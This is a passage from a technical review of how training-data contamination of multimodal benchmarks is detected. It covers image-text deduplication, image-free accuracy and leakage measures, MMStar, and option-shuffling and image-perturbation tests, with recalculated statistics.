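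The program is somewhat less strict than this rule. It first checks whether a training image matches any benchmark image. If so, it compares the example's text with every benchmark item, including items with other images. This helps when several test questions share one diagram, because the closest image match may belong to a different question. But the program can also remove an example whose image matches one test item and whose text matches another.

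The text is of little use for some benchmarks, such as RefCOCO, in which a model locates an object from a short description. For these, the program compares only the images and requires a similarity of at least 0.995. This threshold should exclude most look-alikes, but it may miss cropped or edited copies.

In *12-in-1*, Lu and colleagues instead removed every test image from the training data, whatever text came with it, in case that text revealed an answer. For example, a training photograph might have the caption "A red double-decker bus in London", while a benchmark question about the same photograph is "What colour is the bus?" The caption gives the answer but shares no four-word sequence with the question, so the joint rule would keep the photograph. Yang and colleagues' figure of 33.13% includes cases like this.

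A test image in the training data is less of a concern if the text paired with it doesn't help answer the test question, as Hayashi and colleagues' experiment with artworks suggests. Deleting every test image from the training data is therefore probably stricter than necessary, but deleting only those whose text matches the test's wording is too lenient. It would be better to check whether the training text gives away the answer, as Yang and colleagues did with GPT-4. However, a language model has to judge every matching pair, and it can make mistakes.

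### Material that a search misses

Searches for shared words miss many paraphrases, such as those that *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* found in Olmo 3's training data. They would also miss translations. Lowering the threshold for text similarity catches light rewording, but it also flags more stock questions.

A search can also find contamination only in the data it covers. Joshi and colleagues searched the image-text data but not the text used to train Qwen3, their underlying language model. They acknowledge the resulting risk of unimodal contamination but don't address it, so their 0.19% figure is evidence only about the image-text stage of training.

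### What developers disclosed in 2026

When a developer keeps its training data private, outsiders can't repeat the search and have to rely on what it publishes. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on decontamination and includes two image benchmarks, MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU) and CharXiv (questions about charts from scientific papers).

Anthropic filtered images with perceptual hashes, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a page of outside notes on the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image's general appearance that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the image. According to the notes, some leakage is inevitable despite the filtering.

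*Section 6*, from the same set of notes, reports that a large fraction of MMMU-Pro's images were in the training data because they also appeared in textbooks and on homework sites. Anthropic left the MMMU-Pro results out of the card because it was hard to write equally difficult new versions of the questions. It did have new versions of the CharXiv questions, and the model scored 85.1% on those and 83.2% on the originals. If the new questions were as hard as the originals, this suggests that memorisation added little to the CharXiv score.

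The MMMU-Pro case shows that a developer can filter its images and still train on a large part of a benchmark. A company's statement that it decontaminated its data is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark was absent from training, unless the company also reports how much overlap remained.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists deduplication and classification among the methods for cleaning the training data. The four tests in its multimodal section don't include MMMU-Pro or CharXiv. Anthropic may have dropped them partly because of contamination, but developers also replace older benchmarks when strong models have little room left to improve on them.

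## Testing whether models can answer without the image

Outsiders who can't search a model's training data can still test the model, for example by asking it a benchmark's questions without the images. A model that still gets many of them right must be relying on something other than the pictures, possibly memorised answers. Its score on this test is its image-free accuracy. The idea is older than large multimodal models. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the makers of the original VQA dataset reported scores for models that got only the questions.

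### Multimodal gain and leakage

Image-free accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, because the language model inside a multimodal model may already have been able to answer the questions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, introduced the benchmark MMStar along with two measures that take this into account. Let S_v be a multimodal model's score with images, S_wv its score without them, and S_t the score of the underlying language model before any multimodal training. Then

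multimodal gain = S_v − S_wv

multimodal leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t)

Sphinx-X-MoE, which is built on the language model Mixtral-8x7B, scored 44.8 on MMMU with images and 43.6 without them. Mixtral alone scored 25.7. The images therefore added 44.8 − 43.6 = 1.2 points (the gain), while multimodal training apparently added 43.6 − 25.7 = 17.9 points (the leakage). The MMStar team interprets leakage as a sign that benchmark items were in the multimodal training data.

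Gain depends on the benchmark as well as the model. Averaged over 16 models, it was 50.1 points on MMBench and 5.8 on MMMU. The team suggests that the models' training data had more in common with MMBench than with MMMU. A simpler explanation is that more of MMBench's questions need the image, while many of MMMU's were too hard for these models even with the image.

Leakage can't detect unimodal contamination, because it subtracts whatever the language model had already memorised. It also can't fall below zero. Gemini Pro Vision scored 39.4 on MMMU without images and its language model scored 42.9, so its leakage is 0 instead of −3.5. Averaging leakage over several benchmarks therefore counts chance increases in full but treats chance decreases as zero, which can make random variation alone look like leakage.

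### How the team chose MMStar's questions

The team started with 22,401 questions from six benchmarks: MMBench, SEED-Bench, MMMU, ScienceQA, AI2D and MathVista. Eight large language models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, tried to answer each question without the image. The team kept a question only if at most two of the eight got it right, which left 11,607.

Three experts then picked 1,500 questions by hand. They checked that each answer depended on the image and that most questions required advanced abilities. To cover a range of difficulty, they looked at how many of 16 multimodal models had answered each question correctly. The final benchmark has 250 questions for each of six abilities, which range from recognising the overall scene to mathematics.

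The automatic filter discards some good questions because models guess the answers correctly by chance. If eight models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least three of them would be right 32% of the time. This loss matters little when only 1,500 questions are needed. A more serious problem for contamination is that a question memorised by one or two of the models could pass the filter.

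On the finished MMStar benchmark, the best of 22 language models scored 26.4%, compared with 24.6% for random choice. Eight of the models had been used to filter the questions, which partly explains their low scores, but the others did no better. Somewhat newer models also score low on MMStar without the images. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports image-free accuracy of 29.2% for InternVL2-8B and 26.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both score about 62% with images.

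### Reasons for answering correctly without the image

Contamination is one of several possible reasons for a high image-free score. Another is world knowledge. For example, the MMStar team found a benchmark question that asks "What is the capital of Nebraska?", which can be answered without a map. For 57.2% of ScienceQA's questions and 46.2% of AI2D's, at least six of the eight language models gave the correct answer. Multimodal training may also teach a model new facts through the text in its instruction data, which would increase leakage even if that data contained no benchmark items.

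Some questions reveal their own answers, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has a less obvious example, a question about what recent physical process created a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing. A model without the image correctly answered "a flash flood". Answers may also follow a pattern across a whole benchmark. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that many of the scores that remained without images came from models that always gave the same answer, which happened to be a common correct one.

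A third reason is better answer formatting. Instruction tuning teaches a model to reply with one of the options, whereas the underlying language model may refuse or reply in a form that the scoring program can't read. A multimodal model can therefore score higher than its language model even if it has no additional knowledge.

Finally, the model may have memorised the item. The evidence in the MMStar paper includes a question that seems to require the image but that 16 of 22 language models answered correctly without it. Independent random guesses would almost never produce that result. But language models train on similar text and may favour the same option, right or wrong, so their agreement suggests memorisation but does not prove it.

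### How much of the leakage is formatting

The MMStar paper's tables show that formatting explains much of the leakage. The team tested the language models with no examples in the prompt and again with two, and found that the examples reduced refusals and made the answer formats more consistent. It calculated leakage on these six benchmarks from the scores without examples, because the multimodal models were also tested without examples. The table recalculates leakage with the two-example scores. Monkey-Chat is built on Qwen-7B.

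| Multimodal model | Benchmark | Its image-free score | Language model, no examples | Language model, two examples | Leakage, no examples | Leakage, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey-Chat | MMMU | 32.4 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| Monkey-Chat | SEED-Bench | 36.1 | 7.6 | 32.6 | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| Monkey-Chat | ScienceQA | 71.1 | 52.7 | 63.0 | 18.4 | 8.1 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | MMMU | 43.6 | 25.7 | 35.1 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
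| Sphinx-X-MoE | SEED-Bench | 39.9 | 13.5 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 4.1 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | ScienceQA | 68.4 | 57.2 | 66.3 | 11.2 | 2.1 |

Without examples, Qwen-7B scored 7.6 on SEED-Bench, far below the 24.3 expected from random choice, so it often failed to give a usable answer. On MMMU, two examples cut Monkey-Chat's leakage from 12.6 points to 1.8. The evaluation used MMMU's 900-question validation split, so the difference between two scores on it has a standard error of up to about 2.3 points. Monkey-Chat's remaining leakage could therefore be due to chance, but Sphinx-X-MoE's leakage of 8.5 points probably isn't.

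The two-example figures may be too low, since the multimodal models didn't get any examples, and examples can help with more than formatting. Even so, the original figures clearly overstate what multimodal training added.

In an extreme case on MMStar, Monkey-Chat scored 24.8% without images, almost the same as random choice, while Qwen-7B scored 7.2% even with two examples. The team reports a leakage of 17.6 points in one table and 11.1 in another. Subtracting the second score from the first gives 17.6, but a model that picked options at random would have about the same leakage.

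Sphinx-X-MoE's remaining 8.5 points on MMMU could come from memorised items, facts learned in multimodal training, or practice on similar questions. The leakage score can't distinguish between these, and testing how well it detects memorised items requires models that researchers have contaminated on purpose.

### Letting language models abstain

Song and colleagues tried to separate memory from guessing. They gave MMStar questions without images to six language models used inside multimodal models, and told them to output "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Accuracy ranged from 3.4% for Yi-6B to 25.6% for LLaMA2-7B. The team treats these figures as contamination rates, reasoning that the instruction suppresses lucky guesses.

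The team's own check doesn't support that. On 1,000 questions, LLaMA2-7B scored 44.8% without the instruction and 25.6% with it, and abstained 238 times. The team concludes that nearly half of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses. But if the model had abstained only where it would otherwise have guessed, about a quarter of those 238 guesses would have been correct, so it would have lost around 60 correct answers, and it actually lost 192. The instruction must have changed other answers too, or made the model abstain on questions it could have answered. The starting score of 44.8% is also surprisingly high, because the MMStar team measured 23.8% for the same model.

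LLaMA2-7B probably kept guessing on many of the 762 questions it did answer. Suppose it knew k of the answers and guessed the rest with MMStar's chance accuracy of 24.6%. Then

k + 0.246 × (762 − k) = 256

which gives a k of about 91. On this estimate the model knew about 9% of the answers, not 25.6%, and some of those could come from general knowledge or from clues in the options. Differences between the six models are hard to interpret as well, since a cautious model that abstains often will get fewer answers right.

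Song and colleagues also report that multimodal models whose language models have higher rates tend to look more contaminated in another of the study's tests. The correlation across the six pairs is only about 0.4, which could easily be chance.

*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) found that multimodal models rarely abstain when the images are removed, even with an explicit "unknown" option added. Six of seven models chose it in less than 1% of cases, and InternVL3-8B chose it in 11%. Gemma-3-12B chose "unknown" for 78% of images covered in heavy noise but almost never when there was no image, so the result may depend on how the image is removed.

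### Why training encourages answers without evidence

Ordinary training can produce this behaviour without any contamination, according to Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for the average uncertainty about the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best possible model that uses it by

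H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The information an image adds is the uncertainty about the answer that it removes once the question is known. If the wording of a yes/no question alone makes one answer 90% likely, the image can remove at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit if both answers were equally likely. Training therefore rewards the model less for using the image.

Ordinary training data also has no questions with missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns to decline them. Ahmed and colleagues added blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct response. Models then answered 3–18% of such inputs as if they had valid evidence, down from 45–88%. As a side effect, versions of one model refused 3.5% to 25% of questions with valid images.

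A low score without images doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. The model could have memorised the whole benchmark and still score near zero if it has learned to decline to answer when the image is missing.

### Image-free answering in newer models

Many newer models still answer a large share of benchmark questions without images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already removed the MMMU questions that text-only models could answer.

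| Model | With images | Without images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 |

The team emphasises that, for every model and benchmark it tested, the image-free score was larger than the gain from adding images. But the image-free score includes points that a model would earn by guessing. The paper describes MMMU-Pro's questions as having four options, so guessing would earn about 25 points. Without those points, the images contributed more than the text for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

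Memorisation is a real possibility here, since Anthropic found a large fraction of MMMU-Pro's images in its own training data. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the dataset in the prompt raised accuracy. They attribute this to familiarity with the dataset's patterns and to leaked test items, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

The wording of the prompt affects image-free scores in other ways too. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. The team suggests that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on patterns it doesn't use when asked to guess. Whatever the cause, image-free scores from studies with different prompts aren't directly comparable.

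Another experiment in the same paper gives the clearest evidence that training on a benchmark's public training split is enough for a high image-free score, even without leaked test items. The team removed the images from the training split of ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, and fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on the remaining text. On a held-out test set, the model beat all the leading multimodal models tested, and it beat human radiologists by over 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out a year before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

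In other recent studies, how much scores fall without images depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models averaged 35.5% on 1,116 science questions with images and 21.0% without them. The models mentioned the missing image in only 9.2% of the image-free runs. Ahmed and colleagues found that images added from 1.2 points on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM to 77.3 on DocVQA, which asks about documents. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models that scored 40–69% on ordinary questions with images scored only 5–9% without them.

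Repeating the test helps to rule out luck. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a model without images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. A model should usually repeat a memorised answer on each attempt, but it should also repeat one based on knowledge or a fixed habit, so consistency doesn't prove contamination.

### Removing the questions that models can answer

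Benchmark users can discard questions that models answer without the image, but a strict filter also discards many that models only guessed correctly. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of their three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions, this rule would remove 58% of them. The rule also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, because a question stays only if all three models got it wrong. The team warns that scores on the remaining questions are suitable only for comparing those three models.

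To reduce the effect of lucky guesses, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, collected eight image-free responses from each of five models for each question. They removed a question if more than half of the 40 responses were correct, or more than 80% for yes/no questions. This removed 40.7% of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Average image-free accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D.

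After two further filters removed questions that were too easy or faulty, the average score of 27 models with images fell by 20.3 points. Their ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the original and filtered sets. Questions that don't need the image may therefore inflate scores much more than they distort comparisons between models, although the other filters also contributed to the drop.

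### Training on the test questions to find shortcuts

An ordinary test without images measures what a model can already answer, but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark. For example, over half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark about indoor videos, have the answer "2". Brown and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should look for such shortcuts before release by training a text-only model on the test questions.

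Their method splits a test set into five parts. The team uses LoRA to train Qwen2-7B, a text-only model, on the questions and answers in four parts, then scores it on the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it. The team then subtracts Qwen2-7B's score from before this training, so the difference reflects patterns learned from the test set and not earlier knowledge.

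| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and similar tasks) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The team calculated the changes before rounding. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gives the correct option.)

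VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate many questions from templates, which makes their answers easier to predict. The model learned almost nothing from MMMU, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly relied on knowledge from pretraining. That knowledge could include memorised MMMU questions, which this audit wouldn't detect because it always tests on questions left out of training. A small change in accuracy also gives only a lower limit on how predictable the answers are, since a stronger model might find more patterns.

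Answer formatting can also affect this method's results. Before training, Qwen2-7B often began its CV-Bench answers with a word instead of an option letter. The team gave such answers the credit a random choice would earn. Counting them as wrong would have raised the apparent gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points.

MMStar is better than MMMU for detecting memorised items, because language models score near chance on it and the audit found few patterns to learn. A high score on MMStar without images would therefore be harder to attribute to knowledge or shortcuts.

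The audit is also relevant to seen datasets. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions about other scenes, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score with video rose from 36.7 to 57.1, but its score without video rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7, so most of the improvement may have come from learning the usual answers. When the team removed the most predictable 54% of the test questions, the gap between the fine-tuned model's scores with and without video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same share at random left the gap at 12.4.

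## Testing models on altered versions of benchmark questions

A model's accuracy without images doesn't show whether it memorised the answers, used its knowledge or guessed luckily. Researchers can also test a model from outside by changing the benchmark's questions and checking whether its accuracy falls. Suppose a question asks for the speed limit on a road, and the correct option is "B. 35". If a researcher moves 35 to position C, or edits the picture so that the sign shows 45, a model that has memorised "B" will get the question wrong, while one that reads the sign should do as well as before.

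This works only if the altered questions are about as hard as the originals. Let O be a model's accuracy on the original questions and R its accuracy on the altered ones. Let O₀ and R₀ be the same scores for a clean model, meaning one known not to have trained on the benchmark. Then

effect of memorisation ≈ (O − R) − (O₀ − R₀)

The second bracket removes any difference in difficulty between the original and altered questions. Outsiders rarely have a clean version of the model they are testing, so they often leave this bracket out and treat any fall in accuracy as a warning sign.

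### Shuffled options and reworded captions

Song and colleagues built one such test, MM-Detect. For multiple-choice questions, it shuffles the options so that the correct answer always moves to a new position.

One test for captions uses Google Translate to turn each caption into Chinese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. It then hides one noun, verb or adjective in each version, and the model has to fill in the missing word using the picture. A model that has memorized the original caption should do better on it than on the reworded one. However, the test picks the hidden word at random in each version. It might hide "bike" in one and "green" in the other, so the two blanks may not be equally hard.

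Song and colleagues report two measures. Δ is the model's accuracy on the altered items minus its accuracy on the originals, so a negative Δ means accuracy dropped. Φ, the flip rate, is the share of all items that the model got right in the original version and wrong in the altered one. The team treats a high Φ as a sign that some individual items leaked, even when Δ is near zero.

To check the test, they used the versions of LLaVA-1.5 that they had contaminated with ScienceQA questions.

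| ScienceQA questions added to the training data | Original order | Shuffled order | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 61.5 | about 0 |
| 2,000 from the training split | 64.3 | 63.8 | −0.5 |
| All 1,340 test questions, early in training | 71.5 | 68.1 | −3.4 |
| All 1,340 test questions, midway | 69.4 | 67.3 | −2.1 |
| All 1,340 test questions, late | 70.2 | 66.9 | −3.3 |

Contamination made Δ more negative, and the drop grew as the team raised the share of leaked questions from 10% to 50% to 100%. But Δ greatly understates how much contamination inflated accuracy. Training on the test questions raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points in the original order and 5.9 points in the shuffled order, so about two thirds of the gain remained after shuffling. The models had probably learned the content of the right answers as well as their positions.

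Rewording the captions removed more of the accuracy gained by training on benchmark items. Models trained on 1,000 NoCaps validation items gained 5.2 points on the original captions but only 1.1 points on the reworded ones. Δ fell from −0.9 to between −3.4 and −6.1.

Legitimate training can also cause a drop on the caption test. Training on LLaVA-1.5's usual data gave a Δ of −3.2 on COCO's validation captions, compared with −0.6 without the COCO caption training data. The −3.2 is close to the −3.4 from one of the models trained on the NoCaps validation items used to test it. A drop on captions therefore can't show whether a model trained on a dataset's test items or only on its training split.

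### Comparing the drops with chance

Song and colleagues used the contaminated models to set thresholds for how severe leakage is. On multiple-choice questions, a Δ of −0.2 or lower is minor, −1.6 or lower is partial, and −2.9 or lower is severe. They then tested 12 models on six sets of questions or captions and concluded that contamination was widespread, especially in proprietary models and older benchmarks.

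The scale does not account for chance variation in Δ. On the ScienceQA test sample, a Δ of −0.2 is a net loss of about three answers out of 1,340. Models change many more answers than that when the answer options are reordered, and the gains and losses rarely cancel exactly.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from the difference in score on each question whenever two sets of answers cover the same questions. The same method works for one model on two versions of a benchmark. Each difference here is −1 (right, then wrong), 0 or +1 (wrong, then right). The share of −1s is Φ and the share of +1s is Φ + Δ, so with n questions

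standard error of Δ = √((2Φ + Δ − Δ²) / n)

with Φ and Δ written as fractions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ScienceQA test sample, Φ is 0.124 and Δ is −0.024, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points. The table applies the formula to this result and several others.

| Model and dataset | n | Φ | Δ | Standard error | Δ in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ScienceQA test | 1,340 | 12.4 | −2.4 | 1.3 | −1.9 |
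| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ScienceQA training | 2,000 | 15.3 | −5.3 | 1.1 | −4.7 |
| InternVL2-8B, ScienceQA training | 2,000 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Yi-VL-6B, MMStar | 1,000 | 9.3 | +5.2 | 1.5 | +3.4 |
| Phi-3-Vision, Vintage captions | 1,000 | 14.3 | −5.7 | 1.5 | −3.8 |

Claude's drop on the test questions falls just short of 1.96 standard errors, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives as the usual cut-off for a result that chance would produce only 5% of the time. Claude lost about 166 correct answers and gained about 134. McNemar's test, which *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) uses to look for contamination in tabular data, compares these two counts and gives almost the same result.

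Claude's result would be significant in a one-sided test for a drop, but Song and colleagues made 72 comparisons, and chance alone should produce one or two drops of over two standard errors. Applying the formula to all 72 gives five such drops. Two are on Vintage, a recent set of captioned artworks that the team included as a contrast to older datasets. None are on COCO captions, even though Qwen-VL-Chat and InternVL2 were trained directly on them.

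Claude's drop on the training questions is much too large to be chance, so the order of the options mattered. Memorisation could explain this, but so could a preference for certain positions or letters. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that multimodal models spread their choices fairly evenly on easy questions but could strongly favour one option on hard ones. Shuffling moves every correct answer, so it can raise or lower the score of a model with such a preference. Yi-VL's score on MMStar rose by 5.2 points after shuffling, which memorising the original order can't explain.

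*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a stricter check for text models that tries many orders of the answer options instead of one. It tests whether the model gives the original order the highest probability. Four options have 24 possible orders, so a model with no preference among them would rank the original first in about one in 24 questions. The method needs the model's probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for proprietary models.

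### Flips from guessing

Guessing alone can produce a high Φ. Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses independently among m options on the rest. If its accuracy on the original questions is A, it must be guessing on a share (1 − A) / (1 − 1/m) of them. It guesses right on the original and wrong on the altered version with probability (1/m)(1 − 1/m). Multiplying the two gives

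Φ = (1 − A) / m

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.3% on MMStar. With four options, the formula predicts a Φ of 15.9%, exactly the value Song and colleagues measured.

| Model on MMStar | Accuracy | Φ predicted from guessing | Φ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuyu-8B | 28.2 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 12.9 | 9.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.9 | 10.8 | 5.1 |

For all 12 models, the measured Φ on MMStar is at or below the prediction. It can be lower because a model often makes the same mistake in both option orders. A fixed habit can also raise Φ without any memorization. A model that always picks the first option would get about 25% of four-option questions right, then get all of those wrong when the correct answers moved, giving a Φ of about 25%.

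Φ therefore mostly measures how unsure a model is, and ranking models by it tends to make the weakest ones look the most contaminated. The problem also appears on ScienceQA, where InternVL2 has the lowest Φ of the 12 models on training-split questions (2.0%), even though its fine-tuning data includes ScienceQA.

InternVL2's results also show that passing the test is weak evidence against contamination. The model scored 94.1% on those questions with the answer options in their original order and 93.9% after they were shuffled, but a model that has learned the content of an answer can find it in any position. Song and colleagues acknowledge that MM-Detect can miss such cases, and that developers can defeat the option test by shuffling options during training.

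### Changing the picture and the answer

Shuffling leaves the right answer's wording unchanged, so a model can still recognise it. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, avoid this by editing the picture until a different option is correct. (VLM stands for vision-language model, another name for a large multimodal model.) Their method has four steps:

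1. The program picks one of the wrong options at random to be the new correct answer.
2. GPT-4o looks at the original picture and question and writes a detailed caption for a picture in which the new answer would be right.
3. An image generator draws that picture. A map of the edges in the original image keeps the layout similar.
4. People remove any picture for which the question doesn't have one clear answer.

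The test flags a model for contamination if it scores lower on the altered questions than on the originals. The alterations change the correct answers, so a model that repeats a memorized answer gets the question wrong. The tester doesn't need an uncontaminated model for comparison.

To try it out, the team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B directly on two benchmarks, MMStar and RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes from the company xAI. They used LoRA and three forms of standard fine-tuning and saved each model after one, two and three passes through the data. The test flagged all 48 resulting models and none of the clean ones. These are some of the scores:

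| Benchmark | Model | Original | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 37.78 | 69.29 | +31.51 |
| MMStar | LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA, three passes | 54.34 | 38.18 | −16.16 |
| MMStar | Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.02 | 78.18 | +16.16 |
| MMStar | Qwen2-VL-7B, language model trained, three passes | 98.99 | 55.96 | −43.03 |
| RealWorldQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 52.05 | 56.36 | +4.31 |
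| RealWorldQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA, three passes | 79.55 | 44.77 | −34.78 |
| RealWorldQA | Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 70.45 | 71.36 | +0.91 |
| RealWorldQA | Qwen2-VL-7B, language model trained, three passes | 85.23 | 46.59 | −38.64 |

The Qwen2-VL scores of 98.99 and 55.96 are from the paper's main table. An appendix table lists the same scores for a model trained on a mixture of six benchmarks, while another gives 97.17 and 49.09 for training on MMStar alone. The main table probably contains the mixture results by mistake. The drop is more than 40 points in both sets of results.

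The drop usually grew with the number of training passes, as the team expected. One exception came when the team trained all of Qwen2-VL's parameters on RealWorldQA, where the drops were 35.7, 32.3 and 47.1 points after one, two and three passes.

### Easier questions and damaged models

The clean models' gains show that the altered questions are easier, especially on MMStar. Park and colleagues point out that the new pictures often show the important detail more clearly, such as a road sign that was tiny in the original. The filtering probably contributes too, because people checked that every altered question had a clear answer, while some of the originals may be ambiguous.

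Easier altered questions make clean models less likely to be flagged by mistake, but they can also let a contaminated model pass. If leaked answers raised LLaVA's score on the original MMStar questions by 20 points and changed nothing else, it would score about 58 on the originals and 69 on the altered ones, so the test wouldn't flag it.

The contaminated models did far worse than the clean models on the altered questions. Memorisation could cause this if the models kept giving the answers to the original questions. Heavy fine-tuning on a small dataset could also cause it by harming the models' other abilities.

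Memorised answers alone do not easily explain one of the paper's results. After one pass through the mixture of six benchmarks, with the language model and connector trained, LLaVA scored 34.65 on the original MMStar questions it had trained on, slightly below the clean model's 37.78. With altered pictures, it scored 33.03, about 36 points below the clean model. Fine-tuning may have damaged the model while a little memorisation limited the drop on the original questions.

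A useful control would be to train the same models for the same length of time on similar questions from outside the benchmark. If these models also did worse on the altered questions than on the originals, the test would be detecting damage from training. Park and colleagues did not include this control. It would also help to count how often a model's wrong answer to an altered question is the correct answer to the original question.

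The researchers tested the idea on real photographs from NaturalBench, which contains pairs of pictures for which the same question has different answers. They trained LLaVA on one picture from each pair and tested it on the other. The clean model scored about 66% on both sets. After three passes of training both the language model and the connector, a contaminated model scored 98.63% on the pictures it had trained on and 53.05% on the others. The researchers note on their project page that the questions have two options, so the second score is close to random guessing.

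Most of this 45.58-point gap comes from inflation on the training pictures, where the score rose by 33 points, while the score on the other pictures fell by 13. A model that always repeated the memorised answer would have scored near zero on the other pictures, so this model did not always repeat it.

### How other tests did

Park and colleagues ran several older tests on the same contaminated models. CircularEval rotates the options and gives credit only if the model answers correctly in every rotation. Choice confusion replaces the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated questions, which should make the question much easier for a model that understands it. They also measured multimodal leakage, defined here as the increase in accuracy over the clean model when both are tested without images. The table shows the changes in score for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar after one, two and three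 passes.

| Test | Clean model | LoRA | Standard fine-tuning | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New picture and answer | +31.5 | −8.3, −13.1, −16.2 | −8.5, −11.5, −13.7 | 6 of 6 |
| CircularEval | −11.7 | −23.4, −5.1, +1.2 | −16.0, −26.1, −28.7 | 4 of 6 |
| Choice confusion | +34.1 | +1.0, +15.0, +14.8 | +21.0, +17.4, +12.1 | 0 of 6 |
| Multimodal leakage | Not applicable | +7.3, +10.3, +11.1 | +0.4, +7.5, −10.7 | 5 of 6 |

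The new test did best, partly because of the decision rules. Choice confusion missed every contaminated model because the team flagged a model only if its score fell. Yet all six contaminated models gained much less than the clean model, so comparing their scores with the clean model's could have identified them. By contrast, the team counted a 0.4-point rise in image-free accuracy, or only about two questions, as a success for multimodal leakage.

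Three other methods, which test for memorised text using a model's probabilities or its ability to complete a question, gave no clear signal. The paper also marks Song and colleagues' option shuffling as unreliable but reports no scores for it.

### Paraphrases and weak exposure

A developer might train on reworded test questions, which a search for matching text would miss. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question and kept the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. They trained models on the paraphrases and tested them on the original wording. LLaVA's score on RealWorldQA rose from 52.05 to as much as 63.86, and the contamination test flagged every contaminated model. Rewording the questions did little to prevent detection because the pictures and answers stayed the same in training, and the contamination test changes both.

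Some of the margins were tiny, though. After one pass of LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL scored 72.50 on the original RealWorldQA questions and 71.59 on the altered ones, a difference of four answers out of 440.

In the run that most closely imitated ordinary contamination, the team mixed the RealWorldQA questions into LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples and trained the model for one pass. The model scored 51.82 on the original questions, compared with 52.05 for the clean model, so exposure hadn't raised its score. The test still flagged the model as contaminated because its score fell to 50.00 on the altered questions.

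That drop of 1.82 points is a net loss of eight answers out of 440. By the paired formula, it is less than two standard errors if more than 16 answers changed between right and wrong. Far more probably did, since the model got only about half of each set right and every picture was different. If its results on the two versions were unrelated, about 220 answers would have changed, and the drop would be about half a standard error. This run is therefore weak evidence that the test can detect light contamination.

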